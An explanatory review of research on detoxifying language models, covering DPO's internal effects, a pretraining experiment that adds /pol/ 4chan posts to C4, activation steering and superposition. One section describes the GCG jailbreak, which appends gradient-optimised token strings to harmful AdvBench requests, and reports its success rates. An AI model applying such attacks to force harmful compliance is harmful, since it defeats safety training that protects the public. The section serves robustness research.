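Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, σ is the squashing function that probes also use, and β is a constant. The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training then lowers the loss.

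The model can generate the pairs itself. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. GPT-2 medium wrote the polite continuations normally and the toxic ones while being steered towards toxicity with a probe on its own activations. A model that had never learned to write toxic text would have produced poor examples of what to avoid.

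### What DPO changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues then looked at what DPO had done. Besides attention heads, each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron i adds a fixed list of numbers vᵢ, its value vector, to the model's internal state, scaled by an activation mᵢ that depends on the text so far. The neurons' total contribution is

Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

Some value vectors make swear words more likely, and others do the same for words like "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Lee and colleagues found these toxic vectors by picking those closest in direction to a toxicity probe with 94% accuracy.

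On provocative prompts, DPO cut GPT-2 medium's average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. DPO barely changed the weights. Every set, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction). The toxic vectors were still in the model, but their activations dropped because tiny changes across many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift in the model's internal state, and the shifted state no longer triggered them.

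To test this, they multiplied by ten the weights that control when the detoxified model's seven most toxic vectors switch on. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before detoxification, and perplexity didn't change.

Later work confirmed part of this account and disputed another part. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In all four, the value vectors before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. But the drop in the toxic neurons' activations explained little of the effect. When Yang and colleagues set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, this reproduced 24% of DPO's improvement for GPT-2 medium, 16.5% for Mistral 7B, and about 3% for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

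The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of these shifts lowered toxicity and the others raised it, leaving a net reduction. Some neurons pointed away from toxicity, and DPO made them more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts that lowered toxicity, GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than after DPO, while Llama and Gemma came close. Their analysis simplifies toxicity to a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons lowered toxicity along one and raised it along another.

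An earlier result suggested that toxicity depends on more than a few neurons. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes switching off the most toxic value vectors in several small models. In four of them, including GPT-2 medium, toxicity didn't fall significantly. Lee and colleagues lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 with a single vector, but they subtracted a scaled copy of it from the model's final state, a much stronger intervention than switching off one neuron.

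The explanation based on a few toxic neurons was too simple, but the finding that DPO leaves the model's toxic abilities in place has held up. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions almost anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back. The 2024 paper *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* describes a different method, which projects toxic directions out of the weights. In GPT-2 medium, this method's effect on word probabilities builds up from layer to layer, much as DPO's does.

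Yang and colleagues also turned their analysis into a method that needs no training. It shifts the activations of about 55% of neurons by 1% each, away from the toxic direction. On Llama 3.1, it reduced toxicity on the Detoxify classifier from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as DPO. It raised loss on Wikipedia text from 1.94 to 1.96, compared with 2.69 for DPO. But its output shared fewer words with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences (0.196, against 0.221 for DPO and 0.225 for the original model). A second version found the toxic direction without a probe, using the difference between the average representations of five swear words and five friendly words such as "thanks" and "peace". It reduced Llama's toxicity to 0.318. Ten words were enough to find a usable direction because the model had already learned to represent toxic language.

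### Classifiers outside the model

An output filter that rejects toxic drafts, like the one Welbl and colleagues tested, doesn't rely on what the model knows about toxic language. It only requires that the model sometimes write something acceptable. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are toxic and the classifier never makes a mistake. The chance that four independent drafts are all toxic is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. For a model whose drafts are toxic 60% of the time, it is about 13%. Schick and colleagues rejected the approach partly because it is wasteful when a model constantly produces toxic text.

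TIDE and reward-augmented decoding use an outside scorer to change what the model writes, instead of only rejecting drafts. TIDE usually needs fewer than four rounds of adjustment. In both methods, the scorer alone determines what counts as toxic.

### Which methods should gain most

Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't easily remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, pretraining might as well strengthen it, so that later methods have something clear to work with. If they are right about why exposure helps, the benefit should depend on how much a method uses that knowledge:

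| Method | Where the knowledge of toxicity sits | Expected benefit from toxic pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, self-debiasing, ITI | The model's own probabilities or activations | Large |
| DPO | Example pairs, and the toxicity direction already in the model | Moderate |
| Weight subtraction | Toxic examples, and how separately the model stores toxicity | Moderate, but uncertain |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The choice of polite examples | Small |
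| Anti-expert decoding | Separate fine-tuned models | Small |
| Rejecting or reranking outputs | A separate classifier | None, and more drafts to reject |

Schick and colleagues made an early version of this prediction. They applied self-debiasing to two BERT models and to RoBERTa, a similar model whose pretraining data also included web text, which probably contained much more biased language. The test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence in a pair, so an unbiased model would score 50%. RoBERTa improved by 6.7 points, from 65.5% to 58.8%, while the BERT models improved by 3.7 and 3.3 points. They suggested that RoBERTa gained more because exposure to biased language had made it better at recognising bias.

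This is weak evidence. RoBERTa started further from 50% and still ended up more biased than either BERT model. It moved 43% of the way to 50%, compared with about 35% for BERT, which is a smaller difference than in absolute terms. The models also differ in more than their exposure to biased text. The test measures stereotypes, which aren't the same as toxicity.

A better test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of toxic text and apply methods from several rows of the table to each. If the toxic text helped anti-expert decoding as much as it helped ITI at the same rise in loss, the model's knowledge of toxicity would be a poor explanation for the benefit. The 4chan experiment was a partial version of this test, and its steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, up to a point.

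## What happened when models were pretrained on more and more 4chan text?

Li and colleagues pretrained a small model separately on six mixtures of ordinary web text and 4chan posts, then applied the same detoxification methods to each version. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But after prompting, steering or DPO, the models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none. The size of the advantage depends on the method, the set of prompts, and how much damage to other abilities the comparison allows.

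### The six mixtures

Li and colleagues trained the model from scratch, using the design of Olmo-1B, which belongs to a family of models released with their training data and code. They trained it on C4, the cleaned-up web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. The posts came from the archive described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which holds 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads. All the posts date from June 2016 to November 2019 and come from /pol/ ("Politically Incorrect"), a board notorious for racism and antisemitism.

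Every model trained on the same C4 text, about 20.1 billion tokens, plus 4chan text in proportions of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Because the amount of C4 is constant, no model can do worse just because it saw less ordinary text. However, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. That maximum doesn't quite match the 25% figure, whether it means a quarter of all the text (which would total 26.8 billion tokens) or a quarter of the C4 amount (25.1 billion). On either reading, the 10% model saw roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text.

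Each of the 12 training runs, two per mixture, took at most 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Li and colleagues consider 25% 4chan text far too much for a real model and included it only to make sure the best percentage fell within the range they tested.

To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, then scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. To measure the damage from detoxification, they computed cross-entropy loss on a sample of OpenWebText, an open copy of the corpus behind GPT-2. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran a toxicity classifier over several large training corpora and found OpenWebText the most toxic. A successfully detoxified model should be worse at predicting abusive passages, so part of any rise in loss may reflect the intended change rather than damage.

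### The base models

Without detoxification, models pretrained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output on ToxiGen, at least up to a 20% share. The "clean" model, trained only on C4, scored 41.4 on ToxiGen and 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 and 46.1, so its RealToxicityPrompts score was nearly 50% higher.

The 4chan text did little visible harm to general ability. The average score on eight benchmarks of reading, science and common sense stayed between 51% and 52% for all six mixtures. Li and colleagues also compared models on MMLU after the same number of training tokens, to remove the effect of training on more text. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The largest drop was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 58% with no 4chan text to 50% at 10%. Scores were 56% at 5%, 54% at 15%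 and 57% at 20%, so this looks more like noise than a steady effect of 4chan text.

These stable scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of them had almost no room to fall. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions that mostly have four possible answers, all six mixtures scored 25% or 26%, about the same as guessing. *Dolma* (2024) reports 34.5% for the original OLMo-1B, which was trained on far more text. The test can't show whether 4chan text made a model worse at these questions if the model never learned to answer them.

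Toxicity detection improved with every addition of 4chan text. Each model was given four worked examples and asked whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, and its answers were compared with human ratings. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that stricter filtering makes models worse at identifying toxic text.

### The detoxified models

The main comparison is between the clean model and the 10% model. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and "RTP" stands for RealToxicityPrompts. Weak, medium and strong ITI use steering strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

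| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| ITI, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| ITI, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| ITI, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
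| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

In every treated row, the 10% model is less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. The prompting row is the easiest to interpret, because the two models have the same loss. The paragraph asking for respectful output had no effect on the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score, but it cut the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 24.8.

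Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 5 points and the 10% model's by 33, and it raised each model's loss by 0.03.

The 10% model with weak steering beat two methods that label each training text with its toxicity. It had a lower loss (2.65 against 2.71 and 2.73), a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 28.3 and 30.1), and a lower score on ToxiGen, where the two methods scored 22.0 and 19.0. Li and colleagues write that it beat every baseline in detoxification while keeping the lowest loss, but their figures don't quite support this. Prompting the clean model gave a lower loss (2.62), and strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3), though at a much higher loss.

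For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they also reported results for other shares of 4chan text:

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RTP | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 2.69 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 2.73 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
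| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 2.75 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

4chan text in pretraining helped fine-tuning only a little. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 10% 4chan text scored only about 2 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts than the clean model, and its loss was slightly higher. Fine-tuning lowered the 10% model's score by 20 points and the clean model's by only 3, but nearly all of that difference comes from the 10% model's higher starting score.

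DPO benefited much more from the 4chan text. The model pretrained with 5% 4chan text ended up less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, and its loss was marginally lower too. At 10%, DPO brought the RealToxicityPrompts score down to 13.0, less than half of the clean model's 29.7, though loss was 0.02 higher.

Neither treatment aimed specifically at toxicity. The fine-tuning used general instruction data, including mathematics, science and programming questions. DPO used UltraFeedback, a general collection of responses that an AI system had rated. This may explain why both barely changed the clean model. Training on pairs of toxic and polite continuations, like those Lee and colleagues built for GPT-2, could give different results.

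The results only partly support the idea that toxic pretraining text helps most with methods that draw on the model's own knowledge of toxicity. The small gain from fine-tuning fits that idea. But if it were right, ITI should also have gained more than DPO, and it did so on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts. At a loss of about 2.72, the 10% model's advantage over the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts was roughly 17 points with DPO and 2 with ITI. On ToxiGen, it was about 11 points with DPO and 15 with ITI.

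### Why the best share was near 10%

At all three steering strengths, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan text grew to 10%, then rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level.

A steered model's toxicity equals its base toxicity minus the amount steering removes. Between 0% and 10% 4chan text, base toxicity rose by 8 points, while the amount that weak steering removed rose by 28, so the steered score fell. Beyond 10%, base toxicity kept rising, and the amount removed no longer grew fast enough to offset it. Li and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps 2 billion tokens of /pol/ had already made the model's internal representation of toxicity about as clear as it would get, while further posts kept making the model more likely to write abuse.

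The 10% figure is only approximate. The researchers tested steps of five percentage points, so the real minimum could lie anywhere between 5% and 15%. With DPO, ToxiGen toxicity was lowest at 15%. They describe 10% as the best proportion for a model and corpus as small as theirs, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

They also picked the 10% model because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, then used the same ToxiGen scores in the main comparison. This makes the model look somewhat better than it is, since the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by luck. The distortion is probably modest, because all the steered 4chan models beat the steered clean model. The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, which wasn't used to choose the model.

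### Comparing the models at the same loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favours the 10% model, because the same strength degraded it more. Medium steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.12 and the 10% model's by 0.23. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 10% model's by 0.61. One likely reason is that ITI scales its adjustment to each head's usual variation, which may be larger in a model trained on a lot of abusive text.

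A matched-cost comparison avoids the problem. Li and colleagues reported only three strengths per model, so at any given loss at least one of the two scores has to come from linear interpolation. Between two measured points with losses L₁ and L₂ and toxicity scores T₁ and T₂, the estimate at a loss L is

T(L) = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) · (L − L₁)/(L₂ − L₁)

For example, the 10% model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, which is 81% of the way between the clean model's nearest points, at 2.72 and 2.88. The clean model's ToxiGen score falls from 28.3 to 19.8 between those points, so its estimated score at 2.85 is 28.3 − 0.81 × 8.5, or about 21.4. The table repeats this calculation at four losses, with interpolated scores marked by an asterisk.

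| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8* | 13.3 | 13.7* |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model keeps its advantage at every loss. The clean model's score falls to about 20 only at a loss of 2.88 (a perplexity of 17.8), while the 10% model scores below that at a loss of 2.65 (a perplexity of 14.2).

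On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model leads by about 4 points when steering is light, and the lead shrinks as steering gets stronger. At a loss of 2.85 the lead is 0.4 points, and at 2.88 the clean model is ahead by the same amount. These last two differences are too small to interpret. If individual prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, then with 3,000 prompts per model, sampling alone would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

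The 10% model does slightly better when the models are compared at the same rise in loss instead of the same final loss, because its loss started 0.02 higher. After a rise of 0.23, it scores 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scores about 15.5. The ToxiGen result hardly changes.

The 10% model got the lowest toxicity scores in the experiment, 2.6 on ToxiGen and 7.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, but there is no fair comparison for them because the clean model was never steered as hard. Steering raised the 10% model's loss on ordinary web text to 3.23 and nearly doubled its perplexity, from 13.7 to 25.3. The paper's introduction describes this "new low" in toxicity as coming without harm to downstream performance, but the capability benchmarks cover only the unsteered models.

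The steering procedure may explain why the advantage lasts on ToxiGen and fades on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues used 8,960 ToxiGen statements to train the probes that showed which attention heads detect toxicity. If the steering directions came from the same probes, they suit text like ToxiGen's. The paper also doesn't say whether the 3,000 test prompts were separate from the statements used to train the probes. Subject matter may contribute too, since ToxiGen's hateful statements target minority groups, as do many posts on /pol/, while RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentences from all kinds of web pages.

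### The test with harmful requests

Li and colleagues also tested whether 4chan text in pretraining makes a steered model harder to trick into complying with harmful requests. They used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly improves the string. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that should make a compliant answer more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights to compute these gradients.

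The 200 requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering made a much larger difference than the pretraining data. It cut the success rate by 34 points for the clean model and 43.5 points for the 10% model, even though it targeted toxic language rather than compliance.

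The difference between the two steered models is weak evidence. It amounts to 92 successful attacks against 77, a gap of 15 requests. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

so the gap of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in one direction or the other about one time in eight. The two models probably received the same 200 requests, and a request-by-request comparison could give a sharper answer, but the paper reports only the totals.

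The two models also have different losses under strong steering, 2.88 for the clean model and 3.23 for the 10% model. A model that has lost more of its general ability may fail to write a usable harmful answer for that reason alone. Medium steering would have given the 10% model a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88, but the paper doesn't report attacks at that strength. The test therefore shows that steering reduced compliance, but not whether 4chan text in pretraining helped.

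### How toxic was the 4chan text?

Li and colleagues inaccurately describe C4 as completely clean and 4chan as completely toxic, a contrast that makes the experiment easy to interpret.

*Raiders of the Lost Kek* reports that about 37% of the /pol/ posts have a Perspective score above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27% do for severe toxicity, a stricter attribute meant for very hateful or aggressive comments. By comparison, when Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from the collection of books used to train GPT-1, only 9.1% reached 0.5. Still, more than 60% of the "toxic" text in the experiment doesn't count as toxic by the usual threshold.

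The amount of toxic text measured in C4 depends on the test. *What's In My Big Data?* found toxic terms from a word list in only 0.01% of its documents, which is unsurprising because C4 had already been filtered with a word list. A classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75% of documents. The corpus also still contained 158,000 uses of terms in the word list's category for language offensive to minorities.

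If toxic and harmless posts are about equally long, 37% of the 10% model's 4chan text, or 3.7% of its whole corpus, scores as toxic. The C4 text adds about 0.5%, using the share of toxic documents that Welbl and colleagues found there, for a rough total of 4.2%. GPT-2's training corpus, to which nobody had deliberately added toxic text, has almost the same share, 4.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts short posts and the other whole documents, and toxic posts on /pol/ may well be more extreme than toxic web pages. Still, the "10% toxic" model may have seen about as much toxic text, in proportion, as an ordinary model trained without a toxicity filter, and the clean model may be the unusual one. If so, the experiment is better evidence against strict filtering than for adding toxic forum posts to a corpus that already contains toxic text.

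### What else came with the posts

The 4chan posts differ from C4 in more than toxicity. They are short, anonymous and full of slang, and they reply to one another, whereas C4 consists mostly of web pages written for a general audience. Adding them therefore exposes the model to more of this style of writing as well as more abuse, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

This matters because the results could have come from style. The 10% model may have learned that abuse mostly appears in forum posts. If so, a polite paragraph at the start of a prompt, or a small push on the model's activations, might move it out of forum style and thereby remove most of the abuse. That would explain why weak steering worked so well, and why the formal instruction greatly improved the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score but not the clean model's.

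Leaving forum style behind can't be the full explanation, though, because that should only bring the 10% model back to about the clean model's level. With prompting, the 10% model ended below it, at 24.8 against 31.0. The model may have learned to associate abuse so strongly with forums that it writes less of it elsewhere, or it may have learned a better general concept of toxicity, as Li and colleagues believe. If the association with forums explains the result, the benefit could be smaller for toxic text that looks like any other web page.

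The archive could provide a good control, because its makers published a toxicity score for each post. One could add only the harmless /pol/ posts to C4 in one run and only the toxic posts in another. Both models would train on text from the same forum, with the same topics and slang, so if only the toxic posts made detoxification easier, style would be an unlikely explanation. The posts scored as harmless would still contain some abuse, because the Perspective API misses some of it, perhaps including the board's newer slang.

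*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a similar control with small models trained on BabyLM, a deliberately small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the models significantly less biased and slightly worse at general tasks. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt general performance equally but didn't lower bias as much, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the reduction in bias. The study didn't test whether the models became easier or harder to detoxify.

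The extra text is a smaller concern. The model with 10% 4chan text trained on about a tenth more tokens than the clean model, and more training generally improves a model. But if the extra tokens had helped much, the 10% model should have had a lower loss on ordinary web text, and its loss was slightly higher (2.62 against 2.60). The MMLU comparison at equal numbers of tokens also showed little difference. A better experiment would still have included a model trained on extra C4 in place of the 4chan posts and detoxified in the same way.

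### Would the result hold for a larger model?

The models in the 4chan experiment were trained on very little text by current standards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the next generation of these models, reports training a 1-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion tokens, 150 to 200 times as many as any model in the experiment. The experiment's models may also have been smaller than their name suggests, unless the published dimensions are a mistake. Li and colleagues report 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024, which by a rough count comes to less than half a billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048.

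Training on a larger corpus could weaken the effect. Even if only 0.6% of a corpus is toxic, 4 trillion tokens of it contain about 24 billion toxic tokens, which is more than all the text the clean model saw. So a large model trained on filtered text might learn what abuse looks like from the toxic text the filter missed, and gain little from more examples. This depends on whether a model's concept of toxicity gets clearer with the number of toxic examples or with their share of the corpus. The experiment can't separate the two because they rose together.

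Toxic text might also do less harm to general ability as models get larger and train for longer. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that low-quality text hurts models trained with little computation, while sufficiently large and well-trained models tolerate it and even benefit from it. They also gained something from documents whose words had been shuffled. The paper doesn't measure toxicity, but it suggests that the small rise in the 10% model's loss would not be a serious obstacle for a large developer.

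The OLMo 2 project developed its training recipe on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the recipe also worked well for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, but with smaller benefits. A special mixture of data at the end of pretraining improved the average benchmark score by 37.0% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest. If the effect of 4chan text behaves the same way, a large model would show the same pattern with a smaller gain.

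### Has anyone repeated it?

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026, either with the same mixtures or with a larger model. Later research cites the paper, including *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

A university group could replicate the experiment with modest compute. Each run takes at most 192 GPU-hours (12 hours on 16 GPUs). Training two seeds each on C4 plus toxic /pol/ posts, C4 plus harmless /pol/ posts, and C4 plus more C4 would take about 1,150 GPU-hours, half of what the original 12 runs needed. The toxicity scores would be harder to reproduce. Once the Perspective API has closed, researchers will have to rescore the old models with a different classifier or train them again.

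## Why would more toxic text make toxicity easier to isolate inside the model?

To explain their results, Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity as a direction that overlaps with the directions of common, unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More toxic text should reduce this overlap, so steering could remove toxicity while disturbing other concepts less. They measured the overlap only in a tiny artificial model. In the models trained on 4chan text, they measured how well a probe could detect toxicity, which is a different property.

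### Superposition

If a layer represents each token with M numbers, its activations have room for M directions at right angles to one another. A concept whose direction is at right angles to all the others can change without affecting them. But text has far more properties worth tracking than any layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks handle this by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature (a property of the input that the network represents) is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active as well.

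Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

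Another of their experiments, closer to the question of toxic text, began with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them occurred. When that feature became more common, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it at all. If toxicity behaved like this in a language model, filtering out toxic text would bring the directions of other features closer to toxicity's, and very strict filtering might stop the model from representing toxicity at all. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from such small networks to real ones.

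### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means some other feature has the same or exactly opposite direction. Opposite directions count as overlap because pushing activations away from one feature pushes them towards the other.

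The more two features' directions overlap, the more steering one feature shifts the other. A push of size s along vᵢ also moves the activations by s(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ, the direction of feature j. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, a push of 10 against it shifts the most affected other feature by 8. At an entanglement of 0.2, the shift is 2.

Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features (N) than dimensions (M). A result from signal theory, the Welch bound, gives the minimum for the most entangled feature:

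max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The toy model of Li and colleagues has 12 features and 4 dimensions, so the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. A network can reach it only by spreading the features perfectly evenly. Li and colleagues use 0.43 as the floor for average entanglement, but a single feature can go lower. One feature could have zero entanglement if the other 11 shared the remaining three dimensions. The bound for those 11 would then rise to √(8/30), or about 0.52.

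A language model has many more dimensions than the toy model. In M dimensions, the Welch bound never exceeds 1/√M, however many features there are. The hidden state of the 4chan models has 1,024 numbers, so the bound is at most 1/32, or about 0.03. Within a single attention head, where ITI acts, it is at most 1/8 if the 16 heads in each layer split those numbers evenly. The actual minimum overlap could be higher with an enormous number of features, but the number of nearly right-angled directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So lack of space forces overlap in the toy model, but it need not force much overlap between toxicity and other features in a real one.

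### The toy experiment

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol based on the current one. All three chains used the same four symbols in different orders. One might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D and back to A. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, and each sequence counts as one feature, for a total of 12 features.

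The transformer had four layers and only four numbers per token, so it had to store the 12 features in superposition. Li and colleagues made one chain rarer than the other two and varied how much data it contributed. They trained ten models with different random seeds on each mixture, then used probes to find a direction for every feature.

The rare chain's features started out more entangled than the others. As that chain's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply at first, then approached the other features' average of about 0.8. This supports the idea that rarity makes a feature harder to isolate. That average is nearly twice the minimum of 0.43, which shows how crowded the toy model is.

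Part of that gap may come from the design. Each training sequence belongs to just one of the 12 types, so no two features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to place such features in opposite directions, which the entanglement measure counts as complete overlap. Toxicity does occur with other features, because an abusive sentence also has a topic, a style and a grammar. When features occurred together, their networks placed them at right angles if possible and side by side otherwise, and sometimes merged them into one. If all the abuse in a model's training data came from the same kind of forum post, the model might therefore merge abuse with forum style.

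The toy experiment shows a rare feature catching up with common ones, so it can't explain why steered toxicity rose again once 4chan text passed 10% of the mixture. If anything, the pentagon experiment suggests that a feature keeps gaining space in the representation as it becomes more common than the others. The simpler explanation is still that the base model became more toxic. Li and colleagues leave the exact relationship between a feature's frequency and how well it can be steered to future work.

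### Probing the models trained on 4chan text

For the larger models, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, training each probe on four fifths of them. A probe's accuracy on the remaining 1,792 indicated how clearly its head separated toxic from non-toxic text.

Average accuracy across heads was higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on C4, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. These must be percentage points, because a difference of 1.18 as a proportion would exceed 100%. A gain of about one point is small. For a head with a true accuracy of 70%, the choice of 1,792 test texts alone would produce a standard error of 1.1 points. Averaging over hundreds of heads makes the difference more reliable, but the heads all come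 from the same two models, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The best heads matter more than the average, because ITI steers only the 30 most accurate. Li and colleagues report that the distribution of head accuracy has a "fatter" right tail in the 4chan model, so more of its heads detected toxicity unusually well. This is the stronger part of the probe evidence, though they show only the distribution, not the accuracy of the 30 heads they steered.

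Forum style alone probably doesn't explain the result either, because ToxiGen's machine-written statements look little like 4chan posts. However, the 4chan model could have learned from /pol/ which groups people commonly insult.

In a second test, Li and colleagues examined which words the models link to toxicity. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with that token's vector, a list of numbers. They trained new probes on human-labelled online comments, took the toxicity direction from the most accurate layer, and found the 50 tokens whose vectors were closest to that direction. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic in the C4 model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

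Five extra words in one pair of models are weak evidence, and the lists are hard to interpret. The C4 model's list includes "fool" and "hate", but also "lava" and "WorldCat". The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "nearby" and "helm". It also includes "Jew" and "Jews", ordinary words that /pol/ users often surround with abuse. If the toxicity direction partly encodes mentions of Jewish people, more 4chan text may have made toxicity easier to detect while also entangling the direction with that concept.

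Neither test covered the 10% model, which had the lowest toxicity on ToxiGen after steering. So the probes can't show whether separability improved steadily with more 4chan text or levelled off.

### How many examples does a concept need?

The evidence on data frequency is better for factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear formula approximating how the model gets from the first item to the second. They then used the formula to edit the model's representation of the first item and measured how often the model gave the answer they wanted, such as a different musician's instrument. This success rate, which they call causality, measures control over the output, whereas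 a probe's accuracy doesn't.

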